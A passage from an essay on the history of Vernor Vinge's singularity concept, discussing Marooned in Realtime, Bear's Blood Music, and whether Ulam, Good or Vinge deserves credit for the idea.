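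The complaint is fair, because the milder claim is much easier to defend than the one in *Omni*. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, and many past inventions would fit that description. Someone in 1800 would have found the effects of electricity harder to foresee than those of a better plough. An impenetrable transition is different in kind, and the arguments from physics, competition and goals all count against it.

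Vinge never quite gave up the strong version. At 63, he told Reason that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". The comparison holds only if the gap above us is of the same kind as the gap between a flatworm and a human, which the critics denied. Unlike a flatworm, we can ask what those events might be and work out some limits on them, such as the speed of light.

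Bostrom had pointed out that the strong version also leaves people no reason to prefer one way of bringing about the singularity to another, because nothing they do now would have foreseeable effects beyond it. Vinge didn't accept that consequence. He wrote in 1998 that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", and ten years later he told Orban that in that case human actions could affect the outcome, he hoped for the better.

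## Novels in which humanity disappears

Novelists who believe that nobody can foresee what follows the creation of greater minds have nothing definite to write about beyond that date. The Australian writer Damien Broderick (2012) wondered whether any human history would remain for fiction to imagine, or only "opacity". Within four years of the *Omni* column, Vinge and the American novelist Greg Bear had each tried a way around this problem. Vinge's characters miss the event and come back to an empty planet, while Bear's are present for it, and some of them describe it as it changes them.

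### A way to skip the event

Vinge introduced his method, the bobble, in *The Peace War* (1984). Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California invent a device that encloses anything in a spherical, mirrored barrier that even a nuclear explosion can't break. In 1997 the laboratory's administrators, calling themselves the Peace Authority, take over the world by sealing off weapons, military bases and sometimes whole cities. Everyone assumes that the people inside the bobbles have suffocated. About fifty years later the first bobbles burst, and the crew of a military spaceplane comes out alive because time had stopped inside. A bobble is therefore a one-way time machine. Rebels learn to control how long each one lasts and use this to defeat the Authority.

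Vinge had complained in *Omni* that writers needed a war to keep the future intelligible, but he used one himself in this novel. According to a chronology on the blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012), plagues from the war kill 5.5 billion people by 2010 and another 100 million in 2015, leaving about 400 million. The Authority also bans most technical progress for decades. Vinge expected greater-than-human minds by 2030, but in these novels they cannot have appeared before the twenty-third century. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* points out that the bobbles divide the world in time, whereas *A Fire Upon the Deep* divides it in space.

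### The empty planet

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people whose bobbles burst after some date in the twenty-third century find the cities in ruins and nobody alive. One of them is the president of New Mexico, the last government on Earth. According to Varga's *Put government in a museum* (1987), the country had become a kind of amusement park where tourists came to vote and pay taxes. Feeling unnecessary, the president and his followers jump five hundred years ahead and find no one to govern.

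A couple, Yelén and Marta Korolev, spend fifty million years, most of it in stasis, collecting the few hundred survivors. They hope this is enough people to restart civilisation and eventually reach a singularity of their own. Then somebody tampers with their computers, and Marta is left outside when everyone else jumps ahead in stasis. She lives alone for another forty years and dies. Wil Brierson, a detective whom a criminal had forced into stasis, has to find out who did it.

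Publishers Weekly called *Marooned in Realtime* "a bust" as a mystery. The novelist Jo Walton disagreed in *Murder in deep time* (2009), singling out the diary that Marta keeps on the empty Earth, which also holds the key to the crime. Varga thought Vinge wrote the book to ask what had happened to everybody else, rather than for the murder.

### War, attack or transcendence

The characters have little evidence. In Ramshackle Vampire's chronology, the last traveller leaves in 2210 and the first to return comes out in 2295, leaving 85 years without a witness. Juan Chanson, one of the survivors, claims that some graffiti date from 2230. If he is right, people were still around then and the gap shrinks to 65 years.

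The best physical evidence supports war as the explanation. Della Lu, an explorer who left for another star in 2202, returns in 3400 and finds signs of a nuclear war. But she arrives more than a thousand years after the disappearance, and the signs don't prove that the war killed everyone. By then, people with formidable weapons had also been coming out of stasis for centuries, and they could have caused some of the damage.

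An alien attack would explain why nobody escaped. Lu later spends most of 9,000 years of her own life exploring the galaxy alone, and finds two other civilisations that vanished in much the same way. Three similar disappearances suggest a common cause, but it could equally be an attacker or something that happens to every civilisation once it is advanced enough. Other survivors suspect an ecological collapse, and Jason Mudge, a systems programmer turned preacher, had gone into stasis expecting Christ's thousand-year reign on Earth.

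*The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015) quotes at length a speech that argues for transcendence. The speaker says that almost every measure of progress grew exponentially for two thousand years, and that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence. By about 2250 they could probably have achieved any goal that could be stated objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later, people would still have had goals, but not ones we could understand. The speaker concludes that "to call that time 'the Extinction' is absurd" and that it was a Singularity. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) adds that when the characters reconstruct the last years, they find that innovations that had taken years were taking months and then days, until the record stops.

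This evidence shows that something was speeding up, but not where people went. The important step in the speaker's argument is the increase in intelligence, because exponential growth alone doesn't have to break off at any point.

Critics disagree about whether Vinge settles the matter. Raulerson (2013) argues in the introduction to *Singularities* that the novel considers and dismisses every theory except transcendence. Stephens makes the same argument in such similar words that it hardly counts as a second opinion. Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) argues that Vinge favours transcendence but never says so. SF Encyclopedia's entry on the singularity calls transcendence implied, but its entry on Vinge states outright that an evolving humanity left the Earth behind "like an abandoned playground".

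Ramshackle Vampire's reading is the safest. Ruling out rival theories establishes the remaining one only if the list is complete, and these theories can be true together, since a war could have broken out over the change itself. Vinge was much clearer about the real world. In an afterword that Brand dates to 1985, Vinge predicted that a singularity would come within his readers' lifetimes.

Leaving the question open suits his argument, because humans couldn't reliably interpret the traces of a change they can't understand. But his argument didn't require it, since the departing humans could have left a note saying that they were going and that nobody left behind would understand why. The survivors would then know what had happened without being able to understand it.

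### What the travellers brought with them

Vinge shows the acceleration through the survivors' equipment. They left at different dates, each with the technology of the day, so people from different stages of the acceleration are living side by side fifty million years later. Brierson, who left in 2100, and others from about that time are the "low-techs". The "high-techs" left about a century later and have spaceships, machines they control by thought, and medicine that stops ageing. Each also has more weapons than an entire twentieth-century country had.

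Among the high-techs, even a few years' difference in departure date matters. The Korolevs left in 2201 and Tunç Blumenthal in 2210. In 2207 his company was distilling antimatter from the Sun and planning to build a time machine. In 2209 he went to a conference on the Moon and couldn't understand the discussions, though he gathered that a firm called Stellation had lost interest in the project. Ramshackle Vampire takes this to mean that slightly more intelligent people already found a time machine boring. Blumenthal falls behind even though he takes part in the change, whereas Moravec expected participants to follow it easily.

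One of Walton's readers remembered two couples who left a few months apart. The first spent their life savings on the most advanced equipment available. The second treated the trip like a weekend's camping, yet the supplies they bought at a neighbourhood store were far better. The reader admitted that the details might be wrong, but the example illustrates the device well.

If technology doubled in power every ten years, the century between Brierson and the Korolevs would give them about a thousandfold advantage over him, but the nine years between the Korolevs and Blumenthal would give Blumenthal less than a twofold advantage over them. For those nine years to matter as much as the century before, the doubling time would have to fall from ten years to about eleven months. The travellers' equipment therefore points to growth faster than exponential, although the speech about the Singularity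 mentions only exponential growth.

The inequality also drives much of the plot. The low-techs resent the high-techs, who could destroy them without effort, and the high-techs need the low-techs because a handful of people can't repopulate a planet. Publishers Weekly compared the setting to a Silicon Valley suburb.

### A singularity in the blood

Bear's "Blood Music" appeared in *Analog* in June 1983, five months after the *Omni* column. Its central character, Vergil Ulam, shares a surname with von Neumann's friend, perhaps by coincidence. He turns some of his own white blood cells into tiny computers. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into himself to smuggle them out. They multiply, rewrite their own genes and become intelligent. At first they correct his eyesight and strengthen his body, but then they begin to rebuild him and spread to other people. The narrator,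 a doctor named Edward Milligan, tries to stop them but is already infected, and he keeps narrating as he and his wife lose their human form.

In his 2005 notes, Vinge gave this story as his example of a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, whereas a soft takeoff takes years. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. One way he imagined it starting was as a side effect of "some random, innocent experiment". Ulam's experiment is close to that, though not entirely innocent, because he defied an order to destroy his work.

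The speed is easier to believe with cells than with computers, because cells build their own successors from whatever they eat, while a computer that designs a better computer must wait for someone to build it. If Ulam injects a million cells and their number doubles every eight hours, there will be more than 30 trillion after 25 doublings, or a little over eight days. That is about as many as in a human body. If they double every hour instead, it takes 25 hours.

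Bear had come to see DNA as a self-organising system, something like a neural network, and wanted to take that idea to its conclusion. It is unclear whether cells could think, but DNA certainly has the storage capacity. A human cell contains about six billion letters, at two bits each, or 1.5 gigabytes, so some 80,000 cells could store all the government records that Norman the chimpanzee copied. But a cell takes roughly eight hours to copy its DNA, a rate of only about 50 kilobytes a second. Trillions of cells working at once could make up for this on some problems, but not on those where each step depends on the one before.

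Classics of Science Fiction's *Group Read 27* (2022) calls the story one of the best examples in fiction of "gray goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything around them. Bear noted on his website that people had hailed it as the first nanotechnology in science fiction, and that he and the engineer K. Eric Drexler seemed to have had similar ideas at around the same time. The term "gray goo" fits the way the cells spread but is otherwise less apt, because gray goo has no mind, while Bear's cells are curious about their host and learn to talk to him.

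### What the novel adds

The story ends while the change is still spreading. In the 1985 novel, the cells absorb most of the living things in North America, including people, and join them into a single mass 7,000 kilometres wide. Bear can no longer rely on one infected narrator, so he adds witnesses. Michael Bernard, an expert on the brain, is infected, but he reaches a laboratory in Europe and reports from isolation while the cells change him. Suzy, a young woman in Brooklyn, is resistant and becomes the last human in New York.

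Sean Gogarty, a British physicist in the novel, suspects that reality depends partly on the minds that observe it. The cells add trillions of observers, which makes reality unstable, and they finally leave for a form of existence in which thought needs no physical body. This physics is much more speculative than the novel's biology, and their departure lets Bear end the book without describing the cells' later life.

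The two novels compare as follows on the claims that Vinge's 1993 essay joined together.

| Claim | *Marooned in Realtime* | *Blood Music* |
|---|---|---|
| Change accelerates | over two centuries, then within months and days | within hours to weeks |
| Humans can't foresee what follows | yes, and they can't work it out afterwards | only in part, since the cells explain some of it |
| Minds improve minds | people raise their own intelligence | cells rewrite their own genes |
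| Humans lose their leading place | by vanishing, after which a few hundred inherit the Earth | the cells absorb them |

Vinge and Bear both connect humanity's disappearance with the absence of alien visitors. According to Varga, Vinge asks in his afterword whether other species have already gone through the same metamorphosis. At the end of Bear's story, the narrator supposes that travellers never came to Earth because they had found enough universes in a grain of sand.

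### Whether disappearing means dying

In the novel *Blood Music*, the people whom the cells absorb live on as part of the new civilisation. They did not choose this, and whether they are still the same people is as hard to settle as it was for Moravec's patients, who moved into a computer a few neurons at a time. Bear regarded the novel as both a horror story and a story of transcendence. The original story is closer to horror, because readers watch the bodies dissolve and learn little about what becomes of the people.

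Vinge's survivors can't tell whether the rest of humanity died, and the murder plot raises a similar question about one person, Marta. Another of Walton's readers remarked that she was more marooned than murdered, since she lived to a fairly normal age. The other survivors count her as murdered because they lost her and she lost everyone. By that reasoning, humanity is dead to the survivors even if it is flourishing somewhere else.

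The hopeful explanation has a problem that the characters could have examined more closely. If 100 million people were alive in 2230 and only one in a million refused to transcend, a hundred would have stayed behind, and their descendants might still have been there in 2295. An entirely empty planet suggests that the change took everyone, willing or not, or that the people who refused did not survive it. Transcendence could then have been a catastrophe for some of those who went through it.

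### What each author needs to keep human characters

SF Encyclopedia lists both books as examples of how writers avoid describing the indescribable, Bear by using people who are immune and Vinge by using stasis to skip the event. Each method has a drawback. Bear's immune witness, Suzy, understands very little of what she sees. To show the change from the inside, he relies on people whom the cells have only begun to change, and on cells that simplify their thoughts for a human host.

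Besides putting his survivors in stasis, Vinge had to remove the greater minds. If they had stayed, the survivors would have come out into a world those minds had made, and Vinge would have had to describe it. The minds must therefore leave completely and touch nothing for fifty million years, which is a lot to assume. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that spread at one per cent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, yet Lu finds no sign of one. The minds must have lost interest in the physical universe or left it. Bear's cells leave for much the same plot reason.

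Arthur C. Clarke had used this ending in *Childhood's End* (1953). The last generation of children develops a shared mind, joins a vast intelligence called the Overmind and leaves, and the Earth dissolves while the last man alive describes it. Clarke also includes aliens far more advanced than humans who can't follow the children and don't understand where they have gone. But the children's powers are psychic, not technological, so the book lacks the runaway technology that Vinge and Bear describe. Ramshackle Vampire observes that Clarke's story ends with the departure, whereas Vinge uses it to set up an adventure among the people left behind.

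## Which of these works Vinge knew, and when

Clarke's ending resembles Bear's and Vinge's, but that doesn't show that either of them took it from him. To show that a work influenced Vinge, we need evidence that he knew it before he wrote, and preferably a detail he was unlikely to have got elsewhere. The list in the 1993 essay shows only that he knew the works on it by then, more than ten years after he first used "singularity" in his own sense.

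| Work | Did Vinge know it by 1983? | By 1993? |
|---|---|---|
| Ulam's obituary of von Neumann | no evidence | yes, he quoted it |
| Good's monograph | no evidence, though he remembered another idea of Good's from the 1960s | yes, he quoted it |
| Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* | possibly | yes, probably in a 1969 paperback |
| Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* | possibly | yes, he cited a page |
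| Moravec's essays and books | he met Moravec in 1982, but no evidence that he had read him | yes, *Mind Children* (1988) |
| Lem's *Summa Technologiae* and *Golem XIV* | no evidence | he did not cite them |

### Ulam's sentence

In the 2001 *Locus* interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said NASA asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993, and that in the essay he "also tried to look at precursors." He immediately went on to discuss Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. This suggests that he found Ulam's sentence during that search, about ten years after he coined his own term, but he didn't say when he first read it.

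Vinge's account of how he chose the word also suggests that he didn't take it from Ulam. In a *Wired* interview that arclein (2012) reposted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge*, he said the word probably occurred to him while he was speaking on the 1982 panel. The future after superhuman intelligence reminded him of a black hole, because only a few types of information can come out of one. He used the same comparison in *Omni*. Ulam's "essential singularity" comes from complex analysis, and Vinge, a mathematician, would probably have kept some of the mathematics if he had borrowed the term.

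This is good evidence but not proof. Ulam's obituary appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which Vinge, a mathematics professor, could easily have come across. He could have read it years earlier and remembered only the word. He sometimes remembered an idea but forgot its source, as he did with Good's Meta-Golden Rule. But "singularity" is a common word in mathematics for a place where a pattern breaks down, so two mathematicians could easily have chosen it independently.

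At least once before, Vinge had learned late that another writer had preceded him. Poul Anderson had already written about linking a mind to a computer, and by 1993 Vinge had added Anderson's story to his list.

### Good's rule and Good's paper

Vinge's knowledge of Good's work is harder to date. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he had a "clear recollection" of hearing about the Meta-Golden Rule sometime in the 1960s. If he was right, he knew one of Good's ideas well before the 1982 panel. But the rule is about how to treat weaker minds, so he could have heard about it without hearing about the intelligence explosion. He may also have learned only later that the rule was Good's.

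In 2003 Vinge described his 1966 story and the 1982 panel to Blaschke, then added, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper" on the subject. He thought Good had done "a very clear-cut job with these ideas." His wording suggests that he found the paper after working out his own version. He quoted the paper in 1993, so he could have found it at any time between the mid-1960s and that year.

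Good's monograph is very unlikely to have inspired "Bookworm, Run!", because Vinge began planning the story in 1962 and *Analog* published it in March 1966, at about the time the monograph came out. The general in the story realises that amplified minds would be better at inventing, which is close to Good's argument. Vinge could have read Good's 1962 essay, but there is no evidence that he did. The similarity is probably a coincidence, and not a very surprising one, because anyone who imagines a machine that improves thinking may notice that it would also improve inventing.

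### The books on the list

Some of Vinge's entries show which copy he used. He cited Searle's essay against thinking machines and noted that an anthology was "my source for this reference". He listed a 1961 paperback of Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* and apparently used the date on the foreword to guess when Stapledon wrote it. He listed Alfvén's book under the title of the 1969 American paperback, so that was probably the copy he had.

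Vinge could have read Alfvén's book in any year up to 1993, because the edition he cited doesn't show when he read it. A cited edition gives only the earliest date for that copy, and a reader may have known the work long before or bought the copy long after. For example, Vinge cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* from a 1985 edition, although he noted that *Analog* had serialised it in the 1960s.

The same is true of Stent's book, which came out in 1969. The exact page number suggests that Vinge had the book in front of him when he wrote the essay, and the book clearly influenced the essay. It gave him a detailed picture of a future in which progress stops, and in 1998 he was still using "Gunther Stent's golden age" to name that outcome. But this does not show that Stent influenced the 1982 idea.

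### Moravec's influence and Lem's absence

Moravec's influence on Vinge is the best documented, and it came after Vinge had coined his term. Vinge told Orban that when he first met Moravec, at the 1982 conference, Moravec "already knew all this", so each had reached similar conclusions before they talked. *Analog*, which had bought stories from Vinge, published Moravec's essay in 1979, but we don't know whether Vinge read it.

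By 1993 Moravec had influenced the dates Vinge forecast. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*. Most participants in the 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate.

Vinge also remembered Moravec's objection to the word "singularity." Thirty years after hearing his friend's remark about riding the curve, he was still repeating it in the interview that arclein reposted.

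Lem appears in neither the 1993 list nor the references in Vinge's 2005 notes. Golem's lectures were not published in English until 1984, so Vinge could not have read them in English before he wrote the *Omni* column. He may have read them later and left them off his list, which he compiled partly from memory. Lem's zones of silence resemble Vinge's limit on prediction, but nobody has shown a connection.

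Vinge could not fully explain where his idea came from. When Blaschke asked whether it owed more to science fiction or to mathematics, Vinge said he couldn't tell. In 1998 he suspected that he had also wanted his reasoning about technology to satisfy "some kind of inner needs".

### Three candidates for the credit

People who write about the history of the singularity disagree about who thought of it. Orban told Vinge that von Neumann and Ulam had developed the concept in the 1940s and that Vinge's 1993 essay was one of the first works to reintroduce it. The date has little support, since Ulam never said when his conversation with von Neumann took place. His account of it is one sentence in an obituary, which is too little to show that they had developed the concept.

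Chalmers gave Good a larger role. He also wrote that Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time", and that most later discussion took place in internet forums and popular media rather than in universities. So Good could have been the first to set out the argument even if most people learned it from someone else.

In *Terrible Angels* (2012), Damien Broderick argued that people often deny Vinge the priority he deserves and credit von Neumann and Ulam, or Good, instead. He named Chalmers as an example, but noted that Chalmers also acknowledged John W. Campbell's fiction of the 1930s.

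Vinge himself drew attention to some of the evidence that others had the idea before him. When Chalmers quoted Ulam's sentence about a conversation with von Neumann, he credited Vinge's 1993 essay with pointing it out. Vinge's search for precursors gave more people a reason to name von Neumann as one.

### What Good took from science fiction

Good did not claim that the intelligence explosion was a new idea. After his paragraph on it, he wrote that it was curious how seldom people made the point "outside of science fiction", and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. A page later he called his remarks about the machine's value and its dangers "very real and urgent", and again said they deserved emphasis outside science fiction.

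I. J. Good didn't say which stories he meant. He cited only three works on the intelligence explosion, all his own: the 1951 review of Hartree's book, the 1958 lecture that IBM printed in 1959, and the 1962 essay. His list of more than a hundred references contains no fiction. He described the story about a machine that refuses to design its replacement, but didn't give its title or author.

Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) is the kind of story he could have had in mind. When aliens attack the Earth, people design machines that design still more intelligent machines, until these are powerful enough to win the war. The story contains the central step of Good's argument, more than thirty years before his monograph. We don't know whether Good had read it. Vinge's list doesn't include it, although Campbell was the editor who bought "Bookworm, Run!".

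Readers who know Good only through Vinge's essay will not learn about this debt. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph up to the words "under control", then put an ellipsis and continued with Good's forecast for the twentieth century. The ellipsis omits the next sentence, which is the one about science fiction. The 2013 reprint has a note inside the quotation saying that Good cites three of his own earlier papers, but it still omits that sentence. Vinge probably wanted to save space. His short history therefore begins with von Neumann and Good and turns to science-fiction writers afterwards, whereas Good thought the writers were ahead of the scientists.

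Ideas therefore moved in both directions between fiction and research. Good took at least one objection from a story and may have taken more. Vinge, who wrote such stories, later used Good's paper to explain his own idea.

### First with which claim?

The dispute is partly about what "singularity" means. In 2007 Yudkowsky divided uses of the word into three schools: one about accelerating change, which he associated with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil; one that compares the future to an event horizon, which he associated with Vinge; and one about an intelligence explosion, which he associated with Good. Chalmers called this a useful taxonomy. Because each school has its own founder, people who use the word in different ways can name different founders without contradicting each other.

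Neither Vinge nor von Neumann was the first to claim that change accelerates. Stent took that idea from Henry Adams, who died in 1918. Butler had predicted in 1863 that machines would displace humans. Campbell had written fiction about machines that design better machines by 1932, and Good had turned that idea into an argument by 1958. That idea plays only a small part in Vinge's early work. Norman the chimpanzee doesn't design a successor, and the argument in *Omni* doesn't depend on one.

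Vinge's best case for originality is the limit on prediction, though even this depends on whether we mean the effect or its cause. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann had expected technology to become so advanced that "the situation would be unknowable", and that this much was like his own idea. He was being generous, since only the mathematical term "singularity" in Ulam's sentence implies this, and Ulam may have chosen the term himself.

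Vinge thought his idea differed from von Neumann's in its account of the cause. He told Orban that progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen unless people make or become something more intelligent than humans. If he was right, von Neumann had described the result without its cause. Vinge gave no argument for this claim in the interview, and it is open to doubt, since von Neumann had good reasons in 1955 to think that ordinary inventions already had unpredictable effects on politics.

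Good, Lukasiewicz and Lem had connected greater minds with unpredictability before 1983, and Lem had gone further than Vinge, though he wrote in Polish. But Good and Lukasiewicz made the point in passing, while Vinge made it his main subject and gave it a name. So Broderick's complaint is fair if "singularity" means the point past which greater minds make the future unforeseeable. If it means a runaway process of machines designing better machines, Chalmers was right to credit Good.

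Vinge claimed less credit than Broderick gave him. In the interview that arclein reposted, he said that the idea of superhuman intelligence went back at least to the 1950s, and that the idea that people could not understand it was "probably lurking out there too". He thought his remarks on the panel were important only because of the term "singularity". This is accurate about the panel but too modest about his work as a whole, because he had already written about how amplified minds would change the world in a story that *Analog* published sixteen years before the panel.
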